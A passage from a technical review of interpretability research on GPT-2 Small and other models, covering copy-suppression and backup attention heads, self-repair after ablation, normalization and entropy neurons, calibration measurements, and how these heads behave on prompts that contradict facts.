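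It is also unclear which heads McDougall and colleagues removed to get the 39%. They write that they removed all three name movers, but the caption of their plot mentions only those in layer 9, and the plot includes L10H0 among the heads that respond. If L10H0 was left in place, it contributed to the compensation, and the 39% and the 5% drop come from different knockouts.

McDougall and colleagues count nearly all of the 39% as copy suppression, because replacing the name movers' input removed almost all of the negative heads' preference for "Mary". This classification is reasonable if copy suppression means responding to the name movers' output, but less certain if it means responding only to the predicted token's unembedding direction, since the rest of the name movers' output also raises the negative heads' attention.

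### Opposite responses to the same signal

Backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers differently from negative heads. When the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend less to "Mary" than they otherwise would. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and the backup heads attend more, and both changes help offset the drop in its logit.

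Suppose a later head divides its attention between "Mary" and one neutral position whose attention score is 0. A negative head that attended only to "Mary" would lower the logit by 1.0, and a backup head that did the same would raise it by 1.0. The name mover's output adds 3 to the negative head's score for "Mary" and subtracts 3 from the backup head's score.

| Head | Name mover | Score for "Mary" | Attention to "Mary" | Change in the logit of "Mary" |
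|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Working | 2 | 0.88 | −0.88 |
| Negative | Removed | −1 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Backup | Working | −1 | 0.27 | +0.27 |
| Backup | Removed | 2 | 0.88 | +0.88 |

Each head's contribution rises by 0.61 when the name mover is removed.

The weights contain the same contrast. In McDougall and colleagues' test with 141 names, both negative heads typically gave their highest attention score, rank 1, to the name that a name mover had copied. Rank 141 is the lowest score, and a head with no systematic response would have a median rank of about 71. The table gives the two median ranks for the layer 9 name movers, the lower one first.

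| Later head | Type | Median ranks |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative | 1, 1 |
| L11H10 | Negative | 1, 1 |
| L11H2 | Backup | 141, 141 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 138, 139 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 136, 138 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 114, 134 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 86, 128 |
| L11H9 | Backup | 39, 106 |

Four of the six backup heads in layers 10 and 11 clearly avoid a name that a name mover has copied. L10H1 does so less consistently, and L11H9 responds in opposite directions to the two name movers. This test alone can't identify backup heads, because L11H6, which Wang and colleagues did not select, scores 138 with both name movers. A backup head must also raise the logits of the names it attends to, which depends on its OV circuit.

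L10H0 scores 112 and 140, so the layer 9 name movers reduce its attention to the names they copy. It is a name mover in the intact model and could still contribute more when the other two are removed. The distinction between name movers and backup heads therefore depends partly on how much a head contributes before any heads are removed.

If backup heads responded to whether the model already predicted "Mary", their behavior should depend on the unembedding direction W_U[IO]. McDougall and colleagues tested this by editing the outputs of the name movers and L10H7 as they entered the queries of later heads. One edit kept only the part along W_U[IO], and the other removed only that part. The researchers held the normalization scale at its original value.

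Removing the part of the name movers' output along W_U[IO] barely changed most backup heads' contribution to the logit difference. In another experiment, adding only the part of L9H9's output along W_U[IO] to a backup head's query did not reduce the head's attention to "Mary", although adding more of L9H9's output would be expected to reduce it. So the signal that inhibits these heads is mostly in the rest of the name movers' output, and what it encodes is unknown.

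### L11H10 compensates for L10H7

The two negative heads also interact. L10H7 weakens the prediction of the copied word before the residual stream reaches layer 11, which leaves less for L11H10 to suppress. If L10H7 is removed, the prediction reaches layer 11 at full strength and L11H10 suppresses it more.

Suppose L10H7 subtracts 1.5 from the logit difference and L11H10 subtracts 0.8. If L10H7 is knocked out, L11H10 might subtract 1.3, so the logit difference would rise by 1.0 instead of 1.5. This compensation makes the model worse at the IOI task because it restores some of the suppression of the right answer.

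McDougall and colleagues tested the interaction on OpenWebText. Ablating all of L10H7's indirect paths raised the average loss by 0.0016. Ablating all of them except the path to L11H10 raised it by only 0.0008.

McDougall and colleagues' explanation is that the first ablation causes double suppression, in which L10H7 still lowers the word at the output and L11H10, without its usual input from L10H7, lowers it again. Keeping the path between them prevents this. The sizes of the loss increases fit this explanation, but the researchers were surprised that the KL divergence from the original model hardly changed between the two conditions. If double suppression were common, one would expect it to change the predicted probabilities as well as the loss.

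The circuit scores Wang and colleagues reported for IOI prompts show a similar pattern. Removing L11H10 from their circuit raised the logit difference more when L10H7 was already missing. Neither result is strong by itself, but both follow from two heads in successive layers responding to the same prediction.

### Whole layers: the hydra effect

Compensation also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. In a typical prompt, the model has to name the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball).

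They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each prompt. Before and after each ablation, they computed every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction. For most layers and prompts, ablation reduced that logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect a reduction at least as large as the direct effect, because the ablation might also break something downstream.

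In their illustrative examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. When they removed attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 made up for part of the loss. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its severed heads.

In the intact model, late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top prediction, an effect McGrath and colleagues called "erasure". When an attention layer that supported the prediction was missing, the MLP layers also compensated by lowering the logit less. Erasure resembles what L10H7 does on IOI prompts, except that it takes place in MLP layers, which cannot attend to an earlier copy of the word.

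Together the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. The size of the loss best predicted the later layers' changes at layer 23, where it explained 92% of their variance. Nearly all of the response to ablating that layer came from reduced erasure. Other attention layers compensated much more when earlier layers were ablated. The name "hydra effect" therefore describes only part of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured.

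Ablating whole layers is imprecise because each layer contains many heads with different functions. The reported totals don't show which heads responded or whether the same heads take over on every prompt. McGrath and colleagues listed both as open questions.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda addressed the first problem by removing one head at a time on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the actual next token:

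self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in that logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when that contribution disappears, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For a head that lowers the logit, compensation makes the self-repair negative.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, since most heads do very little on most tokens. On average, the repair was incomplete, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable loss.

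Self-repair varied widely around these averages from token to token. The model could compensate fully for an ablated head on one token and hardly at all on another, and it sometimes overcompensated. In Pythia-410M, the direct effects of head L20H14 were substantial but showed no clear correlation with the change in the logit after ablation. A figure such as 39% for IOI prompts therefore shouldn't be taken as a property of the model in general.

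### Normalization

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, even though no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Only the final normalization could have responded.

If the normalization scale changes from σ to σ′, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and σ is 2% larger than σ′. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = +0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so more than half of the drop is offset even though no later component changed its output.

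The scale σ tends to fall because a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing that output shortens the final vector, and dividing by a smaller σ enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head mattered most. σ fell in 90.66% of cases when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, in 98.75% with mean ablation, and in every case when they set the output to zero.

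Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They calculated this percentage for each token and limited it to between 0% and 100%. Because negative values become zeros, noise alone would produce a positive average. Elsewhere they describe 30% as normalization's share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect matters, not as a precise estimate.

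Normalization probably matters less for the logit difference in the IOI task. A 2% increase in scale adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56. Removing three strong heads together could change σ by much more than 2%, but rescaling can only enlarge a preference for "Mary" that the remaining components still produce.

### Neurons in the MLP layers

Rushing and Nanda also traced McGrath and colleagues' erasure to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they removed L10H11, an attention head just before the final MLP layer, and found the neuron that compensated most on each token. Typically, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less once the head was gone, an effect they call anti-erasure. The negative heads offset the loss of the name movers in the same way.

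A few neurons can account for much of the compensation on a given token. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions and partly cancelled out, so the largest positive changes alone can add up to more than 100% of the repair.

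This line of research continues. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites the work on copy suppression, the hydra effect and self-repair together.

### Repair or a missing stimulus

Removing the name movers also removes the prediction that the negative heads respond to, so the negative heads subtract less, as they would on any text where nothing predicts a copied word. They don't detect damage or take over the lost function, although the word "repair" suggests both.

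A toy model by McGrath and colleagues separates the two cases. An early component writes x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f to x.

- Erasure: f = −x. The output is 0 whether x is present or not.
- Self-repair: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u when x is missing. The output is u in both cases.

Removing x leaves the final output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair, but the later component's own contribution differs. Under erasure, that contribution is negative before x is removed and zero afterwards, while under self-repair it is zero before and positive afterwards. By this test, the negative heads are a case of incomplete erasure, and many of the backup heads come closer to self-repair.

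The term "self-repair" can mislead, as the text about love and war shows. Suppose an early head copies "love", raising its logit, and L10H7 lowers that logit. Removing the early head also weakens L10H7's suppression, so the logit falls by less than the early head had contributed. The usual measure counts this as self-repair, although it preserves part of a wrong prediction. "Compensation" is more neutral because it doesn't imply that the original output was good.

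"Backup" is also a doubtful name for the other heads. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads sometimes move names in the intact model on more general text. The heads also began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers read. So they may be ordinary name movers that rarely act on IOI prompts because earlier heads have already moved the name.

Rushing and Nanda offer a broader explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the error in the current prediction. On this account, the first head able to perform a task does so and writes a signal that the task is complete, which later heads read. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head performs the task. This fits the finding that the backup heads respond mainly to something other than the prediction of "Mary".

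When Rushing and Nanda added the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium back into the head's input, its direct effect shrank, which is some evidence that the output includes a signal that the task is done. But the direct effects of some other heads grew in the same test, and previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired at all. Rushing and Nanda consider the hypothesis speculative, and it describes at most some of a model's heads.

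### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues suggested that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that zeroes randomly chosen values in the network at each step. A model trained this way has to predict well with parts missing, so it could benefit from heads that take over when others fail.

McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, because their Chinchilla model shows the hydra effect and was trained without any form of dropout. Their result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout may still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, a different model doing a different task. A direct test would be to train GPT-2 Small with and without dropout and compare how the two versions respond to the same knockout.

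Later findings make the hypothesis less necessary. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia models, and McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Several of the mechanisms can also arise without pressure for robustness. L10H7 lowers the average loss in the intact model, which is enough to explain why training keeps it, and the final normalization would rescale the output under any training method.

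The backup heads are harder to explain this way. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components, which would reward redundancy as dropout does. Wang and colleagues mention a simpler possibility in a footnote, that heads with different functions across all text can look redundant on a narrow set of prompts. They think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts. The finding that the backup heads move names elsewhere supports their explanation.

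### How important is a name mover?

In the invented example, the name movers have a direct effect of 4.2 on the logit difference, but removing them lowers that difference by only 0.2. Someone who relied on ablation would conclude that they hardly matter, even though they contribute the most to the intact model's answer.

Of the 4.0 gap, 1.6 comes from the change in the negative heads. This is suppression that the intact model applies to "Mary" in response to the name movers. Another 2.0 comes from the change in the backup heads, which is output that the intact model never writes. The MLP layers supply the remaining 0.4. Subtracting the 1.6 from the direct effect gives 2.6, the name movers' contribution after the suppression they trigger. Subtracting the 2.0 as well would instead measure how well the model would manage without the name movers.

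So 4.2 overstates what the name movers contribute in the intact model, and 0.2 understates it. Rushing and Nanda point out that it isn't clear what the "true effect" of a fully repaired component would be. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether to credit the layer that produces the answer or the layers that would replace it, and suggest that formal theories of actual causation might help.

Automated searches that remove components with small total effects could therefore discard all three name movers, since removing them together changes the result by only 5%. Rushing and Nanda think this danger is limited on ordinary text, where repair is partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. A search only has to identify which components belong in the circuit, and an important head usually still stands out after losing part of its measured effect. Rushing and Nanda also warn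 that repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts, and it is nearly complete in the IOI knockout.

Removing heads in combination can reveal effects that removing a single head misses. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Removing one circuit changes nothing, but removing both destroys the model's performance. They therefore tested each head in the IOI circuit by removing it after a chosen set of other heads, usually the rest of its class. Removing each head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, and the backup heads had some of the smallest individual effects.

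## Entropy and calibration measurements

When Wang and colleagues described the negative heads in 2022, they speculated that these heads help GPT-2 Small "hedge" and so avoid a very high loss when it makes a mistake. On this view, lowering the logit of "Mary" can be worthwhile even though "Mary" is usually right, because confident mistakes increase the loss so much.

### How hedging can lower the loss

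The loss in the ablation experiments is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next word. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the words to which it gives a 90% probability should be the actual next word.

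Suppose a model has to choose between two words, and the one it favours is right 90% of the time.

| Confidence in the favoured word | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.020 | 3.912 | 0.409 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 62% | 0.478 | 0.968 | 0.527 |

To lower a model's confidence in its favoured word from 98% to 90%, a component has to reduce that word's logit by about 1.7 (log 49 − log 9). If the word is correct 90% of the time, this makes the prediction worse in nine cases out of ten but improves the tenth enough to cut the average loss by 0.084. Lowering the logit by another 1.7 reduces the confidence to 62% and makes the average loss higher than it was without any hedging. In general, the slope of the average loss with respect to the favoured logit is the model's confidence minus its accuracy, so hedging helps only while the model is overconfident.

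GPT-2 Small doesn't seem to be overconfident about the two names in IOI prompts. Its average logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to about 97% confidence in the right name, while it gives that name the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts. This comparison is rough because the average logit difference doesn't give the average confidence exactly, but it suggests that any benefit from hedging has to come from other text.

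### Contributions to entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ_t p(t) · log p(t)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In the two-word example, it is 0.098 nats at 98% confidence and 0.325 nats at 90%. The model is calibrated at 90%, so its average loss equals its entropy, but at 98% its average loss is about four times its entropy.

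McDougall and colleagues calculated each head's direct contribution to entropy by subtracting its output from the final sum and comparing the entropy before and after. Most heads in GPT-2 Small lower the entropy, as one might expect of components that narrow the prediction to a few likely words. L10H7 raises it and stands out the most. L11H10 and L8H10, which McDougall and colleagues count as a third negative head, also raise it noticeably.

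Copy suppression should have this effect whenever the suppressed word is the model's top prediction. In the earlier three-token model, the head lowers the probability of "love" from 73% to 49% and raises that of "war" from 27% to 49%. The entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.76 nats, whichever word comes next. The loss falls from 1.32 to 0.71 if the next word is "war", but rises from 0.32 to 0.71 if it is "love".

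A head that raises entropy makes the model less certain, but the increase doesn't show whether the model was too certain before. Adding random noise to a confident prediction could also raise entropy. L8H10 does fit the pattern of a hedge on OpenWebText, since its direct effect is harmful on most completions but beneficial on average.

### The overconfidence metric

McDougall and colleagues measured each head's effect on calibration to find out whether the extra uncertainty is justified. They started from the calibration curve, which plots how often predictions come true against the probability the model gave them. A perfectly calibrated model's curve is the diagonal. An overconfident model's curve runs below the diagonal at high probabilities, because its confident predictions come true less often than their probabilities imply, and above it at low probabilities.

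They turned the curve into a single number in three steps:

1. Subtract the diagonal from the model's calibration curve.
2. Take the inner product of the result with the corresponding curve for a perfectly overconfident model, one that only ever makes predictions with absolute certainty.
3. Normalize, so that a perfectly overconfident model scores 1 and a perfectly calibrated one scores 0.

Writing d(p) for the model's deviation from the diagonal and k(p) for that of the perfectly overconfident model, a formula that fits this description is

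overconfidence = ∫ d(p) k(p) dp / ∫ k(p)² dp

An underconfident model gets a negative score. To measure a head's effect on the score, McDougall and colleagues ablated the head's direct contribution, reversed the sign of the resulting change in the score, and divided by the intact model's score to get a percentage.

The example below uses invented figures to show the calculation with three probability levels. It uses a flat curve at 50% in place of a model that is always certain, because such a model makes no predictions between 0 and 1.

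| Predicted probability | Share correct, intact model | Share correct, head ablated | Share correct, overconfident reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 78% | 50% |

The intact model's deviations are +0.08, 0 and −0.08, and the reference's are +0.4, 0 and −0.4, which gives a score of 0.064/0.32 = 0.2. Ablating the head raises the score to 0.3, so the head reduces overconfidence, with an effect of −0.1, or −50% of the original score.

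Deviations at different probabilities can cancel in this metric, so a score of zero doesn't guarantee good calibration. In the form given here, the metric also weights every probability level equally, however few predictions the model makes at that level.

### Which way does L10H7 move the model?

In the published figure, L10H7 reduces overconfidence and most other heads increase it. L11H10 and L8H10 also stand out. According to the accompanying text, however, removing L10H7's direct effect is enough to push GPT-2 Small from net overconfident to net underconfident, which is the opposite of what the figure implies.

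They can't both be right under the paper's definition. If removing a head makes the model underconfident, the score must fall from above zero to below it. After the sign reversal, the head's effect would be more than +100%, so it would count as strongly increasing overconfidence.

The figure is more likely to be correct. Its caption matches the definition, and according to the paper's abstract, L10H7 improves calibration. The other measurements also fit, since removing the head's output lowers the entropy, making the model more certain, but raises the average loss on OpenWebText, as would be expected if the model were becoming more overconfident.

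McDougall and colleagues may have overlooked the sign reversal when they wrote the sentence. If L10H7's effect were close to −100%, someone who read that number as the result of removing the head would conclude that overconfidence disappears, when it would roughly double. The same sentence appears in both the 2023 preprint and the version published in 2024. The evidence supports the claim that L10H7 reduces overconfidence, but there is no good reason to repeat the claim that the model becomes underconfident without it.

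### Calibration or suppression of wrong copies

McDougall and colleagues point out that better calibration may be "merely incidental". If L10H7 mainly corrects naive copying, the model would make fewer confident mistakes, and its calibration would improve as a by-product. In that case, they think "copy-suppression heads" would be a better name than "calibration heads". Measurements on the finished model can't establish why training produces such heads.

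A calibration curve can't show whether a component lowers a copied word's probability everywhere or only in text where the word is more often wrong. Suppose a model gives a copied word a probability of 90% in two equally common kinds of text. The word is right 60% of the time in the first kind and 90% in the second, so it is right 75% of the time overall. The model would become calibrated on these words if a component lowered the probability to 75% in both kinds of text, or to 60% in the first kind only.

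| Adjustment | Probability in first kind | Probability in second kind | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 0.655 |
| Uniform | 75% | 75% | 0.562 |
| Targeted | 60% | 90% | 0.499 |

Both adjustments leave the model perfectly calibrated. The targeted one reduces the loss more because it also adds information, by separating texts where copying works from texts where it often fails. A component that makes the other adjustment only lowers the model's confidence.

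L10H7 targets a particular word, but it's much less clear whether the head suppresses that word more strongly when the copy is likely to be wrong.

Temperature scaling could test whether L10H7 does more than lower the model's confidence overall. This standard calibration method divides all logits by one number, fitted on separate text. Ablating the head's direct effect raises the average loss by 0.0102. If fitting a temperature to the ablated model removed most of that increase, the head would be doing little more than lowering confidence overall. If the loss stayed high, it would have to matter which words the head suppresses and when. The entropy and overconfidence measurements don't include this comparison.

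The measurements also cover only direct effects. When L10H7 is removed, L11H10 partly compensates, so the total effect on calibration could be smaller than the measured direct effect.

### Neurons that change confidence without choosing a word

Some components of GPT-2 Small act much more like a temperature. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies individual neurons in the last MLP layer of several models. One kind, called entropy neurons, has large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits.

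Entropy neurons act through the final normalization. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding maps about a dozen directions in it close to zero, so they have almost no direct influence on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. Their output makes the final vector longer, which raises σ, and dividing by a larger σ shrinks all the logits together.

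Suppose two words score 10 and 4 before division by σ. With σ = 2, their logits are 5 and 2, and the first word gets 95% of the probability the two share. If an entropy neuron raises σ to 3, the logits become 3.33 and 1.33, and the first word still ranks above the second, but its share falls to 88%.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons and measured the change in loss twice, once letting σ change and once holding it fixed. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when σ was fixed. Rescaling accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

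Direct logit attribution holds σ fixed, so it would mostly miss such neurons. By contrast, L10H7 acts mainly by lowering logits directly.

Neuron 2378 in layer 11, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, fits the hedging description better than any of the attention heads. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average value and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents a spike when the model is confident and wrong. In one text, the model wrongly assigns a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduces the resulting loss.

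The same neuron is active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and capped the neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first, which lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Induction heads, which predict how a repeated sequence continues, cause much of this activity. When the researchers forced the induction head L5H1 to attend only to the start of the text, the neuron's activation dropped considerably. Doing the same to L5H5 and L6H9 as well brought the activation close to its level in the first copy.

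GPT-2 Small has at least two ways to weaken a prediction copied from earlier text. L10H7 lowers the logit of the copied word, which can make another word the top prediction, whereas the neuron reduces the model's confidence in whatever it predicts. The two may interact, because the neurons in layer 11 come after L10H7. If removing L10H7 made a copied prediction stronger, an entropy neuron could respond by raising σ further, and measurements of L10H7's direct effect would not include that change.

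Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. These frequencies are the best prediction a model can make with no other information, so moving towards them is another way to express uncertainty. In Pythia-410M, one such neuron moves the prediction towards these frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

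Stolfo and colleagues studied only neurons in the last layer, and they expect that models have other mechanisms for regulating confidence. They didn't test whether negative heads are among them. Their results show that a component can reduce confidence without suppressing any particular word, so models could hedge in ways other than copy suppression.

### Attention heads and confidence in newer models

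Work from 2026 has turned to larger models and to whether whole answers are correct. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) switch off a few attention heads, typically six to eight, to make LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B less overconfident on multiple-choice questions. They group a model's answers by correctness and by whether the model's confidence is at least 50%. For each group, they learn a weight between 0 and 1 for every head to estimate which heads the answers depend on. They then remove heads drawn from those that support confident wrong answers and those that don't support confident right ones.

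For LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the reported expected calibration error (the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.049 with the heads removed and 0.057 with temperature scaling. Accuracy was 61.2% with the heads removed and 60.1% with temperature scaling, but the 61.2% figure has a reported spread of 6.3 points, so the gain could easily be noise.

Removing heads improves calibration here, which is broadly in line with the finding that most heads in GPT-2 Small increase overconfidence. But when Ren and colleagues removed all the heads that supported confident errors, accuracy fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of those heads must also be needed for right answers, and the result doesn't show that any heads exist only to inflate confidence.

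The random-head control is also hard to interpret. Removing a "size-matched" random set of heads reduced accuracy to 21%. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and removing eight at random would not normally lower accuracy that much. The random sets were probably matched to one of the larger masks. If so, the comparison doesn't show that removing the selected heads works better than removing the same number at random.

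*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more selective intervention. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved mathematics problems and answered yes or no to whether it was confident. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, flagged confident answers that were probably wrong, and the method rescaled the outputs of later heads only in those cases. The calibration error fell from 21.9% to 9.2%, and the intervention spoiled 5.1% of the cases where the model had been right to answer yes. This is close to the targeted adjustment in the example above, except that the probe signals when to hold back. It also concerns the model's stated confidence, which can differ from its next-token probabilities.

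*Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (2026) uses "entropy" to mean how widely a head spreads its attention over the text. A simple classifier uses the values from individual heads to estimate whether an answer is correct. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, by contrast, contributes to the entropy of the model's output. A head could attend to a single word, and so have very low attention entropy, while making the model's prediction much less certain.

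## Other tasks and other models

Most of the evidence so far concerns one head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7, on IOI sentences and web text. If copy suppression is a general operation, this head should also suppress copied words in tasks that don't involve names, and other models should contain similar heads. The evidence is much stronger for the first prediction than for the second.

### Anti-induction

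Induction means continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains "lamp river" and later "lamp" again, an induction head at the second "lamp" attends to "river" and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues (2022) also found heads that lower this logit instead. They called these "anti-copying prefix search" heads, which McDougall and colleagues shorten to anti-induction heads.

The original name suggests that such a head searches for the repeated pattern itself. Copy suppression would produce the same result without a search. The induction heads predict "river", and a later head attends to "river" because the model is about to predict it.

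To see whether the same heads are involved in different tasks, McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families (GPT, Pythia and small models with the SoLU activation function) on repeated sequences of random tokens and on IOI prompts. Each score is the negative of the head's direct effect on the right answer. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads for which both were positive. In the first version of the paper, L10H7 has the highest score on both tasks.

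The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it covers only heads with positive scores on both tasks and pools heads from models whose logits may differ in scale. A head with a large output would also tend to score high on both tasks, whatever its mechanism.

The IOI prompts provide a better argument. At the final "to" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head that only searched for repeated patterns would attend to "the", which follows the only earlier "to", and not to "Mary". L10H7 attends to "Mary", so a response to the model's prediction can explain its behaviour on both tasks, but pattern search can't. Removing the induction heads and checking whether L10H7 still attends to "river" would test this directly.

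McDougall and colleagues also scored heads on OpenWebText, using only positions where the most likely next token, according to the logit lens, had already appeared. Some heads suppressed copied tokens only on web text or only on repeated random tokens, but none suppressed them on one and promoted them on the other.

### Prompts that contradict a fact

On repeated random tokens, as on IOI prompts, the copied word is always right, so suppressing it always makes the prediction worse. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts where the copied word is wrong, typically ones like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple".

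"Competition of Mechanisms" tested GPT-2 Small on 10,000 prompts that state a false fact and then repeat the statement without its final word. The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with plausible false alternatives, as did a similar set for Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 Small gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases. The attention layers contributed more to this preference than the MLP layers did.

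Most of the heads responsible are known from the IOI task. Campregher et al., who reran the experiments, report that the four heads that most favour the false word are the three name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) and one of the backup heads (L10H10). The two that most favour the true word are L10H7 and L11H10. All the highly active heads attend to the false word, whichever answer they favour. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the heads that favour the true word do so by penalizing the false word and hardly promote the true one.

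Here, then, the negative heads push the model towards the right answer.

### Scaling the attention

To test whether these heads affect the answer, Ortu and colleagues multiplied one attention weight in each head, the weight from the last position to the false word, by a factor α:

A → α · A

They did this after the softmax and left the head's other attention weights unchanged. With α = 5, the head writes a vector five times as large from the false word's position. If the original weight was above 0.2, the new one exceeds 1, which can't happen in the intact model. The experiment therefore shows what the head's output does when amplified, but is weaker evidence of how much the head matters at its normal strength.

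Campregher et al. repeated the experiment on L10H7 and L11H10 with several values of α and different prompt wordings. The plain pattern is "iPhone was developed by Google", and the "Consider" pattern is "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google". The table gives the number of prompts, out of 10,000, for which GPT-2 Small predicted the true word.

| First sentence | Second sentence | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
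|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 65 | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| Plain | Consider | 87 | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 | 13 |
| Consider | Plain | 506 | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
| Consider | Consider | 6 | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |

The column for α = 1 shows the intact model. In the first row, switching off the two heads' attention to the false word (α = 0) reduces the number of true answers from 412 to 65. So at normal strength the two heads account for about 350 true answers in 10,000, and the model still nearly always copies the false word. Amplifying the heads makes the model give the true word about half the time. At α = 100 the model gives neither word in most cases.

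When Campregher et al. amplified random heads from the same layers, the model mostly kept giving the false word for values of α up to 10. The gain in the table therefore comes from these particular heads, not from amplifying attention in general.

The model copies most often when the two sentences have the same structure. Campregher et al. suggest that induction is stronger in that case and needs stronger suppression, which would explain why α = 10 works best when the structures match and α = 5 when they differ. Similarly, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that the logit of the false word fell markedly when they replaced the second sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:".

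Ortu and colleagues say they kept only prompts that the model completes correctly when nothing contradicts the fact. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts in the GPT-2 Small set meet this condition, and 9,137 in the Pythia-6.9B set. After filtering the prompts properly, they still reproduced the main findings about the heads.

With different wording, the number rose from 5,179 to 7,651. So 5,179 isn't an upper limit, and its closeness to the roughly 5,000 true answers in the first row doesn't mean that amplification recovered every fact the model knew. The false statement probably helps by showing what kind of answer to give. After "developed by Google", a company name is a more likely continuation than "the".

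### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

If the heads favour facts, one might hope to make a model more truthful by strengthening them. Campregher et al. set out two hypotheses about how the heads work:

- Selective suppression. The heads lower words that the model considers false.
- General suppression. The heads lower whatever the model is copying, so they will also lower a true word that appears in the prompt.

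To tell these apart, they replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". They then amplified the heads' attention to that word. If the suppression is selective, this should do little harm.

Amplifying attention heads in GPT-2 Small made it give the true answer less often. The rate fell steadily as α increased, to less than 90% at α = 5 and less than 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B, with three of its own heads amplified (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8), also fell below 70% at α = 10. Its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

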